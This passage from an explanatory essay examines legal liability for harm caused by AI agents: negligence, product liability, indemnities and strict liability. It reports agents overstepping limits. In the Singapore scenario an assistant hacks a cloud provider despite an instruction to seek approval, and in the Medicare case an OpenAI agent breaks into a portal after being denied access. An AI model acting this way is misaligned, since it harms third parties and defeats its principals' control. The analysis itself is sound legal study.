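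Lord Sumption set out five conditions for such a duty. The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, like a pupil, a patient or a prisoner. She must already be in the defendant's care, in a relationship that implies a duty to protect her. She must have no control over how the defendant performs that duty. The defendant must have delegated to a third party a function that is an essential part of the duty, along with the care and control of her that the function involves. Finally, the third party must have been negligent in performing the delegated function itself. The Supreme Court decided only that the authority owed the duty. The High Court found in 2015 that the swimming staff had been negligent, which made the authority liable.

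Suppose a hospital hires a company to sort patients by urgency, and the company's AI agent marks a woman having a stroke as non-urgent. If the company never tested the agent on stroke cases, the hospital could well be liable, however carefully it chose the company. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the fifth condition would probably not be met, because no person was negligent. A retailer selling chairs to adults would almost certainly owe no such duty.

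### When the supplier or developer has to pay

A claimant who sues a supplier for negligence has to find out how the supplier built and tested its system. She has less to find out in a product liability claim, because the manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless. But courts have often disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

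In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets people converse with AI characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the app, killed himself. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged supplier of a component, which suggests how a model developer could face a claim.

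This was an early ruling, and the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She didn't find that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial or appeal tested her reasoning.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, and therefore AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product or of a defective component, which could include the model. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

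The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving her case, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. If a home-management agent turns off a family's heating in January and the pipes burst, the family can claim for the ruined kitchen. If the same agent spends €3,000 on the wrong flights, the family can't claim under the directive, because they have lost only money. The manufacturer that paid a forged invoice couldn't claim under it either.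 The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What an indemnity changes

An organisation that can't claim under product liability law has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Many contracts cap what the supplier must pay, often at a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. One AI provider's terms went further and made business customers "solely responsible" for its mistakes.

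An organisation with enough bargaining power may obtain an *indemnity*, a promise by its supplier to reimburse certain losses. Suppose a hardware shop's AI assistant gives dangerous advice about wiring, and a court awards a burnt customer $400,000. If the supplier has promised to indemnify the shop up to $60,000, the shop must pay the customer the full $400,000 and then recover $60,000 from the supplier, which leaves it $340,000 worse off. With an unlimited indemnity it could recover everything, but if the supplier went bankrupt first, the shop would still owe the customer $400,000.

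The indemnity therefore determines which company bears the cost, but doesn't change the shop's duty to the customer. If the shop goes bankrupt, the customer normally can't claim under the indemnity, because she wasn't a party to the contract. Before relying on an indemnity, the shop should check that it covers personal injury, since many AI suppliers' indemnities cover only copyright claims. It should also ask whether the supplier has the money or insurance to pay, as some insurers now exclude AI losses.

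The law limits how far companies can shift losses onto the public. In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU directive goes further by preventing manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to the people it protects. Businesses have more freedom to allocate financial losses between themselves.

### Alice's assistant and the cloud provider

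When Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, the minister responsible said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for an agent's error, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. IMDA then convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials to consider the problem. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta but, judging by its list of members, nobody from a consumer organisation. Its discussion paper, published in May, tests the law of negligence on an imaginary case.

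Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y. She gives it access to a document with her contact and credit card details, which a cloud company, Z, stores for her. She tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She later instructs it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance at that hour, so the assistant can't open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it.

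The attack prolongs Z's downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the assistant describes the attack as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's approval, but it goes ahead because Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

Z and its customers would have trouble with the first step of a negligence claim, showing that Company Y owed them a duty of care. Anyone can foresee that a badly made agent might cause harm, but Y had no relationship with Z, and if it owed Z a duty, it might owe one to everyone. The arguments for a duty are that Y sells its product for use at scale and that people already expect software companies to fix security flaws.

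Next, the claimants have to show that somebody took less care than they should have. The model developer may have trained its model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed the weaknesses it knew about. Company Y may have tested the assistant, included an approval feature and warned users about unexpected actions. The browser tool worked as intended, although its supplier could perhaps have blocked more. Alice gave a sensible instruction and could hardly have stayed up to watch. If they all acted reasonably, the claim fails against each of them.

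If someone was careless, the claimants must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. The assistant's written reasoning suggests that a clearer instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since it ignored the one she gave. But IMDA cautions that such text may not accurately describe how a model reached its decision. The assistant's evidence might therefore help to clear Alice without establishing who was at fault.

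The last difficulty is that the type of harm must have been foreseeable, though the exact way it happened need not be. A firm that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it might still be liable if the agent caused them in an unexpected way, by stealing from other users' accounts. It is less clear that a company could foresee a data breach from an assistant that books classes. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so even unexpected harm is foreseeable. If courts accepted that without defining the type of harm, the foreseeability requirement would do very little to limit liability.

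### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Within weeks, a real agent did something similar. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested statistics from a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent broke in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It obtained public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

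OpenAI developed the model, set the task and ran the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, so it had no customer or supplier to blame for this harm. A company spokesperson said that the models "took actions we did not intend". In a Californian court, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, though a claimant would still have to prove the other elements of the claim.

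A claimant also has to know that something happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. OpenAI didn't notify Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

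Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The potential claimant therefore relied on OpenAI, the company it might sue, to learn that it might have a claim.

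Even with that knowledge, the government would have little to claim for. It could cite the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but nobody has identified a patient who suffered a loss. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

Whether OpenAI committed a crime is unresolved. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether the company had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the access was lawful. But a central Australian offence requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if no one at the company knew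 what the agent was doing.

The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of them is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model caused harm and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the company knew, much as British regulators don't have to prove knowledge to penalise a senior manager.

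Another recommendation, a legal duty to report such incidents, would probably do more for victims. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a duty and that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

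The incident also weakens a defence that Company Y might have used in the Singapore scenario. In May 2026 a developer could argue fairly plausibly that nobody expects an assistant to hack a server that denies it access to a document, but that would be much harder to argue after the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

### Do victims go uncompensated?

The case of the customers whose documents leaked from Z's servers is the best evidence that present law is inadequate. They never chose to deal with Alice's assistant, and Z, the only company they had a contract with, had followed industry security standards. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the customers can recover nothing under negligence law. They then bear the losses from the identity theft, while the developer and Company Y keep what they earn from the agent.

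Even if somebody was careless, the victims may be unable to prove it. Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong in a trained model. The cost alone would stop most people from trying. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its own agents' past activity, and it already had the data. If a leak costs 2,000 people $500 each, they lose $1 million in total, but none of them would pay an expert $50,000 to recover $500.

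Defenders of the present law reply that it has never guaranteed compensation for every accident. If a careful driver has an unexpected heart attack and hits a parked car, the car's owner may get nothing from him. Courts can also adapt by inferring carelessness from an accident that careful people don't usually cause, much as Rivers did with the chatbot, or by looking at what an organisation gave its agent. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, said in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as credentials or tools. Most of the Singapore group thought that existing law could deal with many cases, though claimants would face serious practical difficulties.

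This reply is convincing for customers like Moffatt, who can claim against the company that served them, but much weaker for strangers. The driver didn't choose his heart attack or profit from it, whereas a company chooses to release an unpredictable agent and profits from doing so.

The main alternative is *strict liability*, which would make a company pay for the harm its agent causes even if it took care. The Singapore group was divided on this. Opponents feared open-ended losses that would keep firms out of some markets, and objected that it would treat companies that test their agents like those that don't. But careful companies should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often, which gives them a reason to keep testing.

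The fear of unlimited losses is more serious, and the group discussed ways to address it, such as capping liability or applying it only to high-risk uses. It also considered making one company compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the others. Combining a cap with that rule would make sense for agents that break into other people's systems. Z's customers could claim from Company Y up to the cap without having to prove which company was careless, and Y could argue with the model developer about the rest.
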